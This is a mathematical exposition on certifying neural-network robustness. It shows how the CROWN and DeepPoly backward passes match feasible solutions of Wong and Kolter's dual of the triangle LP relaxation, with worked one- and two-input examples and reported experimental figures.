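| Coefficients on ReLU outputs | $a_i^\top$ | $\mathbf\Omega^{(i)}\mathbf W^{(i)}$ | $w'$ before the ReLU substitution |
| Coefficients on pre-activations | $\hat a_i^\top$ | $\mathbf\Omega^{(i-1)}$ | $w'$ after the ReLU substitution |
| Choice of line by sign | $D_i$ | $\omega^{(i-1)}$ | $\max(0,w')$ and $\min(w',0)$ |
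| Accumulated constant | $\sum\hat a_{i+1}^\top b_i+\sum r_i$ | $\sum\mathbf\Omega^{(i)}(\mathbf b^{(i)}+\mathbf\Theta^{(i)})$ | $v'$ |
| Concretization | $a_1^\top x-\epsilon\lVert a_1\rVert_1$ | $\mathbf\Omega^{(0)}\mathbf x_0-\epsilon\lVert\mathbf\Omega^{(0)}\rVert_q$ | substitution of the input intervals |
| Pass for an upper bound | $c=-e_j$, then negate | $\mathbf\Lambda,\ \lambda,\ \mathbf\Delta$ | exchange $a^{\le}$ and $a^{\ge}$ |

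The constants look different only because Zhang and colleagues write a line as slope times $(y+\beta)$. In that form $\beta$ shifts the pre-activation just as a bias does, so the intercept $\mathbf\Theta$ joins $\mathbf b$ inside the bracket. The concretization entries agree as well. If input $j$ ranges over $[x_j-\epsilon,x_j+\epsilon]$ and has coefficient $w'_j$, DeepPoly's last substitution gives

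$$\max(0,w'_j)(x_j-\epsilon)+\min(w'_j,0)(x_j+\epsilon)=w'_jx_j-\epsilon|w'_j| ,$$

and summing over $j$ produces the $\ell_1$ norm. DeepPoly's input set can be any box, with a different width for each coordinate, while Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for $\ell_p$ balls.

The symbols $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ have different meanings in the two papers. DeepPoly uses $\lambda$ for the lower slope of one neuron, while CROWN uses it for the matrix of upper and lower slopes chosen during the pass for an upper bound. DeepPoly uses $\gamma$ for the set that an abstract element represents, while CROWN uses it for a final numerical bound.

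The translation applies to ReLU networks. Both methods also bound the sigmoid and tanh functions with one line above and one below, but they use different lines when a neuron's range contains 0. CROWN's upper line starts at the curve's left end point and touches the curve further right, at a point found by binary search. DeepPoly's upper line passes through the right end point, and its slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. The two methods can therefore return different bounds on sigmoid and tanh networks, even though the backward pass is the same.

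## The Wong–Kolter dual network

Wong and Kolter also compute their bound in one backward sweep, but they derive it from the triangle LP rather than by substituting bounding lines. They attach a multiplier to every constraint in the LP and solve the conditions on the multipliers one layer at a time, from the output to the input. The result is a dual feasible solution, so by weak duality its value is a lower bound on $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$.

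### Multipliers and stationarity

Stable neurons need no multipliers of their own, because $z_{i,j}=0$ or $z_{i,j}=\hat z_{i,j}$ can be substituted directly. The other constraints get the following multipliers, in the paper's notation:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i$ | $\nu_{i+1}$ | free |
| $z_1\le x+\epsilon$ | $\xi^+$ | $\ge 0$ |
| $z_1\ge x-\epsilon$ | $\xi^-$ | $\ge 0$ |
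| $z_{i,j}\ge 0$, unstable | $\mu_{i,j}$ | $\ge 0$ |
| $z_{i,j}\ge\hat z_{i,j}$, unstable | $\tau_{i,j}$ | $\ge 0$ |
| $(u_{i,j}-l_{i,j})z_{i,j}-u_{i,j}\hat z_{i,j}\le -u_{i,j}l_{i,j}$, unstable | $\lambda_{i,j}$ | $\ge 0$ |

The *Lagrangian* adds each constraint, times its multiplier, to the objective. Leaving out the indices $i,j$ inside the last sum, it is

$$\begin{aligned}
L={}&c^\top\hat z_k+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top(\hat z_{i+1}-W_iz_i-b_i)+(\xi^+)^\top(z_1-x-\epsilon)+(\xi^-)^\top(x-\epsilon-z_1)\\
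&+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i}\bigl[-\mu z+\tau(\hat z-z)+\lambda\bigl((u-l)z-u\hat z+ul\bigr)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

At any feasible point of the program the equality terms are zero and the inequality terms are zero or negative, so $L$ is at most $c^\top\hat z_k$. Minimising $L$ over all real values of the variables, feasible or not, therefore gives a lower bound on $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$. But $L$ is linear in each variable, so this minimum is $-\infty$ unless every variable has coefficient zero. Setting the coefficients to zero gives the *stationarity conditions*. With the shorthand $\hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$, they are

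$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{from } \hat z_k: && \nu_k=-c,\\
&\text{from } z_1: && \xi^+-\xi^-=\hat\nu_1,\\
&\text{inactive neurons, from } \hat z_{i,j}: && \nu_{i,j}=0,\\
&\text{active neurons, from } z_{i,j}=\hat z_{i,j}: && \nu_{i,j}=\hat\nu_{i,j},\\
&\text{unstable neurons, from } z_{i,j}: && (u_{i,j}-l_{i,j})\lambda_{i,j}-\mu_{i,j}-\tau_{i,j}=\hat\nu_{i,j},\\
&\text{unstable neurons, from } \hat z_{i,j}: && \nu_{i,j}=u_{i,j}\lambda_{i,j}-\tau_{i,j}.
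\end{aligned}$$

The paper's appendix prints the last condition with $\mu$ instead of $\tau$, which is a slip given how the appendix assigns the multipliers.

Once these conditions hold, only constants are left in $L$:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i-(x+\epsilon)^\top\xi^++(x-\epsilon)^\top\xi^-+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i}u_{i,j}l_{i,j}\lambda_{i,j}.$$

The dual problem is to maximise this expression. The conditions run backwards through the network, with $\nu_{i+1}$ determining $\hat\nu_i$ and, for a stable neuron, $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ determining $\nu_{i,j}$. For an unstable neuron, three multipliers have to satisfy two equations, so the equations do not fully determine them.

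### Why the upper and lower multipliers need not both be positive

Suppose that, for some unstable neuron, $\lambda$ is positive and so is $\mu$ or $\tau$. The bound then combines the upper side of the triangle with a lower side. Cancelling $z$ from such a pair leaves only $\hat z\ge l$ or $\hat z\le u$, so the overlap between the upper and lower multipliers contributes only the constraint that the pre-activation stays within its intermediate bounds.

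The program's constraints on earlier layers usually already imply $l\le\hat z\le u$. When they do, LP duality provides multipliers on those constraints that prove the same inequality or a stronger one. We can then cancel the overlap and adjust the earlier multipliers without lowering the bound. Working from the last hidden layer to the first removes every overlap, because each step changes multipliers only in layers not yet treated.

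The condition holds for intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic, CROWN, DeepPoly, and Wong and Kolter's own algorithm, since none of these is sharper than the triangle LP on the earlier layers. It can fail if the bounds come from an exact solver. For example, we can change the constant in the first section's one-input network from 0.8 to 0.4 and feed the output into another ReLU. The new ReLU's pre-activation ranges over $[-0.1,0.4]$, but the relaxed first layer allows values up to 0.65. If we give the linear program the exact range and minimise the negative of the new ReLU's output, the optimum is $-0.4$, but dual solutions without overlapping multipliers give a bound of at most $-0.6$.

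Wong and Kolter justify the step by complementary slackness, the rule that at an optimum a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. The upper side and a lower side both hold with equality at the corners $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$, where the exception above arises, although Wong and Kolter argue that they cannot. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat that argument in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Salman and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping $\hat z$ inside $[l,u]$ when they minimise the Lagrangian. The gap between the upper and lower bounding functions is then never negative, so cancelling the overlap cannot lower the minimum. However, this gives a different dual. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* points out, the multipliers match the nodes of the dual network only if the program has no separate bounds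 on the activations.

### The layer rule

Write $[v]_+=\max(v,0)$ and $[v]_-=\max(-v,0)$, so that $v=[v]_+-[v]_-$ and both parts are non-negative. (Some papers, and one passage of Wong and Kolter's appendix, give $[v]_-$ the opposite sign.) Without overlap, the condition from $z_{i,j}$ splits into

$$(u_{i,j}-l_{i,j})\lambda_{i,j}=[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_+,\qquad \mu_{i,j}+\tau_{i,j}=[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_- .$$

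The only remaining choice is how to divide $[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_-$ between the two lower sides. Let $\alpha_{i,j}\in[0,1]$ be the share that goes to $z\ge\hat z$, so $\tau_{i,j}=\alpha_{i,j}[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_-$ and $\mu_{i,j}=(1-\alpha_{i,j})[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_-$. Substituting into $\nu_{i,j}=u_{i,j}\lambda_{i,j}-\tau_{i,j}$ gives $\nu=s[\hat\nu]_+-\alpha[\hat\nu]_-$ for an unstable neuron, where $s=u/(u-l)$ is the slope of the upper line. Sorted by sign, the rule for the whole layer is

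$$\nu_{i,j}=\begin{cases}s_{i,j}\,\hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{unstable neuron, } \hat\nu_{i,j}\ge 0,\\ \alpha_{i,j}\,\hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{unstable neuron, } \hat\nu_{i,j}<0,\\ \hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{active neuron},\\ 0 & \text{inactive neuron}.\end{cases}$$

As in the one-input example, $\alpha$ is the lower slope. (With the misprinted condition it would be the weight on $z\ge 0$.) For an unstable neuron the rule is a leaky ReLU, an activation function with slope $u/(u-l)$ for positive inputs and $\alpha$ for negative inputs. In a leaky ReLU the slope for negative inputs is usually no larger than the slope for positive inputs, but here $\alpha$ may exceed $u/(u-l)$. Alternating this activation with multiplication by $W_i^\top$ gives the *dual network*, which takes $-c$ as its input and runs from layer $k$ to layer 1. It is the backward pass of CROWN with all signs reversed.

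An optimal $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 requires both lower inequalities to hold with equality, so $\hat z=0$ at the program's optimum. The origin is a corner of every triangle, and linear programs have optima at corners of the feasible set, so this case may be less rare than Wong and Kolter expect. In the one-input network from the first section, for example, the optimum lies at $t=0$ and requires $\alpha=\tfrac34$.

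### Theorem 1 and the objective J

Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 states the dual of the triangle LP as

$$\text{maximise}\quad J_\epsilon(x,\nu)\quad\text{over all }\alpha_{i,j}\in[0,1],$$

where the dual network computes $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$ from $c$ and $\alpha$, and

$$J_\epsilon(x,\nu)=-x^\top\hat\nu_1-\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}b_i^\top\nu_{i+1}+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i}l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+ .$$

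The sum over $b_i$ is the contribution of the biases. The centre $x$ of the input ball contributes $-x^\top\hat\nu_1$, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can subtract at most $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$. This norm comes from $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$. Stationarity fixes only their difference, $\hat\nu_1$, and raising both entries for one coordinate by $\delta$ lowers the dual objective by $2\epsilon\delta$. The optimal $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$ are therefore the positive and negative parts of $\hat\nu_1$, which add up to its absolute value in each coordinate.

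The last term is the explicit penalty for the relaxation. It appeared in the Lagrangian as $ul\lambda$, which equals $l[\nu]_+$ because $\lambda=[\hat\nu]_+/(u-l)$ and, for an unstable neuron, $[\nu]_+=u[\hat\nu]_+/(u-l)$. Like the constant $r_i$ in CROWN's pass, it is never positive, and a neuron contributes to it only when the bound uses the upper side of that neuron's triangle, which here means $\hat\nu>0$.

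The same term can also be derived one neuron at a time, as *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) shows for the slopes that Wong and Kolter use. An unstable neuron enters the Lagrangian through $\nu\hat z-\hat\nu z$, which we minimise over its triangle. If $\hat\nu>0$, the minimum lies on the upper side, where the terms in $\hat z$ cancel because $\nu=u\hat\nu/(u-l)$, leaving $l\nu$. If $\hat\nu<0$, the expression is $|\hat\nu|(z-\alpha\hat z)$, and its minimum is 0, at the origin, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The slope $\alpha$ therefore does not change the term at its own neuron and affects the bound only through the value of $\nu$ passed on to earlier layers.

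Because each term $l[\nu]_+$ belongs to a single neuron, these terms are also useful in branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases with a chosen neuron on or off. Splitting makes the neuron stable and removes its term. To choose which neuron to split, the BaBSR rule estimates the gain using this term and the change in the neuron's bias contribution. Fukuda and colleagues extend the rule to problems that compare two runs of a network.

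The one-input network shows the calculation. The input ball has $x=0$ and $\epsilon=1$, and the dual network starts from $\nu_3=-1$. The output weights are 1 and $-1$, so $\hat\nu_2=(-1,1)$. The first neuron's value is negative and is multiplied by $\alpha$, while the second neuron has range $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac32]$ and slope $\tfrac34$. Hence $\nu_2=(-\alpha,\tfrac34)$ and $\hat\nu_1=\tfrac34-\alpha$. The biases are 0 and $\tfrac12$ in the hidden layer and 0.8 at the output, so

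$$J=0.8-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34-|\tfrac34-\alpha|-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=0.05-|\tfrac34-\alpha| .$$

This is the bound that the first section obtained by combining inequalities directly.

### The best slopes and the fixed slope

Every $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ gives non-negative multipliers that satisfy stationarity, so every run of the dual network returns a valid lower bound on $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$. Maximising over all the slopes gives $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$, provided that the intermediate bounds meet the condition above. This is because removing the overlaps from an optimal dual solution puts it in the form of a dual network for some $\alpha$ without lowering its value. Theorem 1 thus describes the whole triangle relaxation, with both lower sides of each triangle, even though a single run uses only one combined lower line per neuron.

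The dual in the original multipliers is a linear program whose equality constraints link each layer to the next. The change of variables that gives the dual network satisfies these constraints automatically, but slopes from different layers then multiply one another, so $J$ is not in general concave in $\alpha$. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) criticise the reformulation for this reason in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They propose another dual of the same relaxation, with explicit bounds on the activations. This dual is convex, and its multipliers are unconstrained.

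Wong and Kolter do not optimise the slopes in practice. They set

$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{u_{i,j}}{u_{i,j}-l_{i,j}}$$

for every unstable neuron. Positive and negative values of $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ then have the same slope, and the layer rule becomes $\nu_i=D_i\hat\nu_i$, where the diagonal matrix $D_i$ has entries 0, 1 and $u/(u-l)$ for inactive, active and unstable neurons. The pass is now linear in $c$. The matrices no longer depend on the signs met on the way back, so one set of them serves every specification.

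The lower line is parallel to the upper one, as in Fast-Lin. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* lists Wong and Kolter's method under the triangle relaxation and Fast-Lin under the parallel relaxation. This classification fits Theorem 1, but Salman and colleagues note that the method recovers Fast-Lin with the fixed slope.

In the one-input example, the fixed slope is $\tfrac12$ for the first neuron, which gives $J=-0.2$, compared with 0.05 for the best slope. In the conjugate-function argument in the paper's appendix, the extra term in the bound is inside a positive part $[\cdot]_+$ that stays at zero for every $\alpha$ up to 1. This agrees with the single-neuron calculation above, where the slope had no local penalty. The appendix incorrectly justifies the fixed slope $u/(u-l)$ as the largest $\alpha$ that adds no extra term. The real advantage of the fixed slope is linearity.

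### Algorithm 1: computing the intermediate bounds

Wong and Kolter compute the intermediate bounds layer by layer with the dual network itself. Their Algorithm 1 uses linearity to avoid starting a new backward pass at each layer. It stores the matrix products and extends them forwards:

1. For the first hidden layer, set $\hat\nu_1=W_1^\top$ and $\gamma_1=b_1^\top$, and compute $l_2$ and $u_2$ exactly from the input ball.
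2. At layer $i$, use $l_i$ and $u_i$ to sort the neurons into inactive, active and unstable ones, and form $D_i$.
3. Multiply $\hat\nu_1$, every stored $\nu_j$ and every stored $\gamma_j$ from the right by $D_iW_i^\top$. Then store two new items, $\gamma_i=b_i^\top$ and $\nu_i$, which consists of the rows of $D_iW_i^\top$ that belong to unstable neurons.
4. Compute the bounds for the next layer and return to step 2.

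After step 3, each column of $\hat\nu_1$ holds the coefficients of one neuron in layer $i+1$ on the input. The $\gamma_j$ carry the biases, and the rows of $\nu_j$ record how strongly each unstable neuron in layer $j$ affects the neurons now being bounded. With $\psi_i=x^\top\hat\nu_1+\sum_{j=1}^{i}\gamma_j$, the bounds are

$$\begin{aligned}
l_{i+1}&=\psi_i-\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_{1,:}+\sum_{j=2}^{i}\sum_{h\in\mathcal I_j}l_{j,h}[-\nu_{j,h}]_+,\\
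u_{i+1}&=\psi_i+\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_{1,:}-\sum_{j=2}^{i}\sum_{h\in\mathcal I_j}l_{j,h}[\nu_{j,h}]_+ ,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{1,:}$ takes the $\ell_1$ norm of each column. These are the values of $J$ for $c=I$ and $c=-I$, with the sign of the second reversed. One set of products provides both bounds.

DeepPoly's two-input example from the previous section makes a short test. The first hidden layer has bounds $[-2,2]$ for both neurons, so $D_2$ has $\tfrac12$ twice on its diagonal, and

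$$\nu_2=D_2W_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\nu_1=W_1^\top D_2W_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All biases up to this point are zero and the ball is centred at 0, so $\psi_2=0$. For $x_7$, the first column gives an upper bound of $1+2\,(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=3$ and a lower bound of $-1$. For $x_8$ the bounds are $-2$ and 2. DeepPoly found $[0,3]$ for $x_7$, which made that neuron stable. With the parallel lower line the neuron counts as unstable, although $x_7$ is a sum of two ReLU outputs and cannot be negative. The first output still provably exceeds the second, but the lower bound on their difference falls from 1 to 0.25.

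Most of the computation goes into passing an identity matrix through the network, with one row for each input dimension, and then passing one further row for each unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer. If every neuron is unstable, the amount of work is of the same order as CROWN's, but it is much smaller when few are. Wong and Kolter called this computation the part of their method that scales worst, and considered it infeasible for inputs the size of ImageNet images.

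### Wong and Kolter's check of tightness

Because $J$ and the intermediate bounds are differentiable in the weights, Wong and Kolter use them to train networks by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

In Appendix B of the paper, Wong and Kolter tested how much the fixed slope loosens the bound. They solved the triangle LP exactly for a convolutional MNIST classifier and compared its optimum with $J$ under robust training, random initialisation and standard training. They describe the bounds on the robustly trained network as extremely tight, especially compared with the other two, but they published the comparison only as plots.

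The appendix does give figures for a second test, on a dataset of human activities recorded by smartphone sensors. Here Wong and Kolter trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at five values of $\epsilon$. They compared the proven bound on the error rate with the error caused by the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that moves every input coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

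| $\epsilon$ | Error under attack | Proven upper bound | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.20% | 22.80% | 9.20% |
| 0.1 | 36.62% | 37.09% | 15.74% |
| 0.25 | 64.24% | 64.47% | 47.66% |
| 0.5 | 67.32% | 67.86% | 47.08% |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 81.80% |

The true worst-case error lies between the error under attack and the proven bound, and these two differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. This gap includes the losses from both the triangle relaxation and the fixed slope. The agreement at $\epsilon=1$ means little, because the network already misclassifies 81.80% of the inputs without an attack.

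All five networks were trained to make this bound small, and training tends to remove the conditions that loosen it. In the robustly trained MNIST network, only a small share of the neurons in each hidden layer were unstable. The gap is much wider for the networks with standard training in the main experiments. On the activity data at $\epsilon=0.05$, projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps, produced an error rate of 63.82% on such a network, while the proven bound was 81.56%. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, the figures were 81.68% and 100%, so the method certified no images. For the robustly trained MNIST network, they were 4.11% and 5.82%.

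## Why a CROWN bound is a feasible solution of the dual

CROWN's backward pass starts from the specification vector $c$, and Wong and Kolter's dual network starts from $-c$. Both then alternate between multiplying by $W_i^\top$ and scaling each neuron by a slope. Given the same intermediate bounds and lower slopes, their vectors differ only in sign and they compute the same bound. Every CROWN or DeepPoly bound on a ReLU network is therefore the value of a dual feasible solution of the triangle LP, although neither derivation uses a linear program.

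### The proof

Fix the intermediate bounds and choose a slope $\alpha_{i,j}\in[0,1]$ for every unstable neuron. As before, the backward pass has coefficients $a_i$ on the ReLU outputs $z_i$ and $\hat a_i$ on the pre-activations $\hat z_i$. The first step is to show that

$$\hat\nu_i=-a_i\quad(i=k-1,\dots,1),\qquad \nu_i=-\hat a_i\quad(i=k,\dots,2).$$

(The hats sit on opposite sides because $\hat\nu_i$ is the value entering the dual network's activation, while $\hat a_i$ is the coefficient on $\hat z_i$.)

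The proof is by induction from the output to the input. At the output, $\nu_k=-c=-\hat a_k$. Now suppose that $\nu_{i+1}=-\hat a_{i+1}$. The step through the weights gives

$$\hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}=-W_i^\top\hat a_{i+1}=-a_i .$$

For the step through the ReLUs, take neuron $j$ of layer $i$.

- If the neuron is active, both methods multiply by 1. If it is inactive, both multiply by 0.
- If it is unstable and $a_{i,j}\ge 0$, CROWN uses the lower line and sets $\hat a_{i,j}=\alpha_{i,j}a_{i,j}$. Here $\hat\nu_{i,j}=-a_{i,j}\le 0$, so the dual network also multiplies by $\alpha_{i,j}$. (At zero the slope makes no difference.)
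- If it is unstable and $a_{i,j}<0$, CROWN uses the upper line and sets $\hat a_{i,j}=s_{i,j}a_{i,j}$. Here $\hat\nu_{i,j}>0$, so the dual network also multiplies by $s_{i,j}$.

In every case $\nu_{i,j}=-\hat a_{i,j}$, which completes the induction. CROWN's choice of line by sign is thus the same operation as splitting $\hat\nu$ into $[\hat\nu]_+$, which is non-zero where CROWN takes an upper line, and $[\hat\nu]_-$, which is non-zero only where it takes a lower line.

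It remains to compare the two values. Substituting the result into the dual objective $J$ from the previous section gives

$$J=a_1^\top x-\epsilon\|a_1\|_1+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\hat a_{i+1}^\top b_i+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i}l_{i,j}[-\hat a_{i,j}]_+ .$$

The first three terms already appear in the formula for $p_{\mathrm{back}}$, so we only need to compare the last sum with the contribution from CROWN's constants $r_i$. A neuron on its lower line has $\hat a_{i,j}\ge 0$ and contributes zero to both. A neuron on its upper line has $\hat a_{i,j}=s_{i,j}a_{i,j}<0$ and contributes $-a_{i,j}s_{i,j}l_{i,j}$ to both. The two are therefore equal, and $J=p_{\mathrm{back}}$.

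The last match follows directly in Zhang and colleagues' notation, where the upper line has $\beta=-l$ and its intercept contributes $\hat a\cdot(-l)=l\,\nu$ to the bound.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) explains this term for Fast-Lin, where the two lines are parallel. A relaxed neuron then outputs $s\hat z+\delta$, where the offset $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and $-sl$. The relaxed network is therefore a linear network in which an adversary perturbs the input and every unstable neuron. To minimise the specification, the adversary sets $\delta=0$ where the coefficient $a$ is positive and $\delta=-sl$ where it is negative. Together, these offsets change the output by exactly $\sum l[\nu]_+$.

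### The multipliers behind a backward pass

The previous section expressed an unstable neuron's multipliers through $\hat\nu$. Since $\hat\nu=-a$, we can also read them off the backward pass. Without indices, they are

$$\lambda=\frac{[-a]_+}{u-l},\qquad \tau=\alpha\,[a]_+,\qquad \mu=(1-\alpha)\,[a]_+ .$$

for the upper side, $z\ge\hat z$ and $z\ge 0$ respectively. For the input ball, $\xi^+=[-a_1]_+$ and $\xi^-=[a_1]_+$ complete the solution.

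The inequality $p_{\mathrm{back}}\le p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ from the first section now follows from weak duality. The earlier restriction on where the intermediate bounds come from matters only for whether the best slopes reach $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$. Each of CROWN's intermediate bounds is likewise the value of a dual solution for a shorter network.

DeepPoly's two-input network shows the multipliers at work. Back-substitution gave an upper bound of 5.5 on $x_{11}$, using the upper side of the triangle at three unstable neurons, all with range $[-2,2]$. For that range the upper side is the inequality $4z-2\hat z\le 4$. The coefficients in the matrix version of the pass were $-1$ for $x_{10}$, $-\tfrac32$ for $x_5$ and $-\tfrac12$ for $x_6$, so the multipliers $\lambda$ are $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac18$. Multiplying each inequality by its $\lambda$ gives

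$$x_{10}\le 0.5x_8+1,\qquad 1.5x_5\le 0.75x_3+1.5,\qquad 0.5x_6\le 0.25x_4+0.5 .$$

These are the three replacements DeepPoly made. Back-substitution therefore adds up constraints of the linear program, using weights it computes along the way. The constants on the right add up to 3. For this pass, which bounds $-x_{11}$ from below, $\sum l[\nu]_+$ is $-3$.

The table lists the matches for a lower bound on the specification. DeepPoly's quantities follow from the earlier dictionary between its notation and CROWN's.

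| Backward pass | Dual network |
|---|---|
| Start at $\hat a_k=c$ | Start at $\nu_k=-c$ |
| Coefficients on ReLU outputs, $a_i$ | $-\hat\nu_i$ |
| Coefficients on pre-activations, $\hat a_i$ | $-\nu_i$ |
| $a_{i,j}<0$: upper line, slope $s_{i,j}$ | $[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_+=-a_{i,j}$, which fixes $\lambda_{i,j}$ |
| $a_{i,j}\ge 0$: lower line, slope $\alpha_{i,j}$ | $[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_-=a_{i,j}$, divided between $\mu_{i,j}$ and $\tau_{i,j}$ |
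| Upper-line intercepts, $r_i$ | $\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i}l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+$ |
| Biases, $\sum\hat a_{i+1}^\top b_i$ | $-\sum\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i$ |
| Concretization, $a_1^\top x-\epsilon\lVert a_1\rVert_1$ | $-x^\top\hat\nu_1-\epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$ |

### Sign conventions

The minus signs in the table appear only because Wong and Kolter write the equality constraint in the Lagrangian as $\hat z_{i+1}-W_iz_i-b_i$. With $W_iz_i+b_i-\hat z_{i+1}$ instead, $\nu_i$ would equal $\hat a_i$.

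Authors define the negative part with opposite signs. Here, as in Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1, the negative part of $-2$ is 2, and the rule for an unstable neuron has a minus sign before the lower slope. Salman and colleagues, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, use $\min(v,0)$, so the negative part of $-2$ is $-2$ and the rule has a plus sign.

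Combining the definition from one paper with the rule from another changes the lower slope to $-\alpha$. For positive $\alpha$, the line $z=-\alpha\hat z$ lies above the ReLU at every negative $\hat z$, so it is not a valid lower bound on the ReLU.

### The lower slope as a division of weight

As in the first section's example, the lower line $z\ge\alpha\hat z$ is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight $1-\alpha$ on $z\ge 0$ and $\alpha$ on $z\ge\hat z$. When the neuron has a coefficient $a>0$, the backward pass multiplies this inequality by $a$, which gives the multipliers $\mu=(1-\alpha)a$ for $z\ge 0$ and $\tau=\alpha a$ for $z\ge\hat z$.

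DeepPoly and CROWN's adaptive rule use slope 0 or 1, which puts all the weight on $z\ge 0$ or $z\ge\hat z$, respectively. Wong and Kolter's fixed slope $u/(u-l)$ splits the weight between $z\ge 0$ and $z\ge\hat z$ in the ratio $-l$ to $u$. For a neuron with range $[-1,3]$, a quarter of the weight goes to $z\ge 0$ and three quarters to $z\ge\hat z$.

Every slope in $[0,1]$ is dual feasible, as the previous section showed, and no slope outside that interval is. A slope of $\alpha=1.2$ would make $\mu=-0.2a$, and the line $z=1.2\hat z$ would lie above the ReLU for positive $\hat z$. A negative slope makes $\tau$ negative, and its line lies above the ReLU for negative $\hat z$. So a line through the origin is a sound lower bound exactly when the multipliers $\mu$ and $\tau$ are both non-negative.

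Conversely, a backward pass can reproduce any dual feasible solution without overlapping multipliers, including $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$. The lower slope at an unstable neuron is $\tau/(\mu+\tau)$ if $\mu+\tau>0$, and any slope works if $\mu+\tau=0$. Searching over lower slopes is therefore equivalent to searching over dual solutions of this form.

### A one-input example

Let the input $t$ range over $[-1,1]$ and take the network

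$$f(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)+0.5 .$$

The second neuron's pre-activation ranges over $[0,2]$, so the neuron is active and outputs $t+1$. The first neuron is unstable because its pre-activation ranges over $[-1,1]$. On this interval $f(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-0.5t=0.5|t|$, so the true minimum is 0, at $t=0$.

In matrix form, $W_1=(1,1)^\top$, $b_1=(0,1)^\top$, $W_2=(1,-0.5)$ and $b_2=0.5$. The specification is $c=1$, and the input ball has centre 0 and radius 1. The two calculations run as follows:

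| Step | Backward pass | Dual network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $\hat a_3=1$ | $\nu_3=-1$ |
| Through $W_2$ | $a_2=(1,-0.5)$ | $\hat\nu_2=(-1,0.5)$ |
| Through the ReLUs | $\hat a_2=(\alpha,-0.5)$ | $\nu_2=(-\alpha,0.5)$ |
| Through $W_1$ | $a_1=\alpha-0.5$ | $\hat\nu_1=0.5-\alpha$ |
| Biases | $0.5-0.5=0$ | $0.5-0.5=0$ |
| Relaxation term | $r_2=0$ | $l[-\alpha]_+=0$ |
| Bound | $-\lvert\alpha-0.5\rvert$ | $-\lvert 0.5-\alpha\rvert$ |

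Slopes 0 and 1 both give a bound of $-0.5$, and slope 0.5 gives 0. The triangle LP minimises $z_{2,1}-0.5t$ over the triangle with corners $(t,z_{2,1})=(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The objective is 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at these corners, so the optimum is 0. Slope 0.5 therefore reaches the LP optimum, which here is also the true minimum.

The unstable neuron has $u=-l$, so slopes 0 and 1 tie under both CROWN's adaptive rule and DeepPoly's rule. CROWN takes slope 1 and DeepPoly takes slope 0, and either choice loosens the bound by 0.5. Wong and Kolter's fixed slope is $1/(1+1)=0.5$, which is the best choice here, although it was not on the first section's one-input network.

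With $\alpha=0$, the loss arises because the backward pass bounds $z_{2,1}$ from below using only $z_{2,1}\ge 0$, not $z_{2,1}\ge\hat z_{2,1}$. The final linear function is $-0.5t$, which has its minimum of $-0.5$ at $t=1$. This bound is the output at the relaxed point $t=1$, $z_{2,1}=0$, $z_{2,2}=2$, since $0-0.5\cdot 2+0.5=-0.5$. The point satisfies every constraint of the triangle LP except $z_{2,1}\ge\hat z_{2,1}$, which would require $0\ge 1$. The real neuron outputs 1 at this input, and $f(1)=0.5$.

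With $\alpha=1$ the relaxed point is $t=-1$ and $z_{2,1}=-1$, which violates $z_{2,1}\ge 0$. Zhu and colleagues point out that in larger networks, too, the solution behind a CROWN or Fast-Lin bound can contain negative ReLU outputs, which no real network produces. With $\alpha=0.5$ the final linear function is 0 everywhere, so every input minimises it, including $t=0$, where the relaxed neuron and the real one both output 0.

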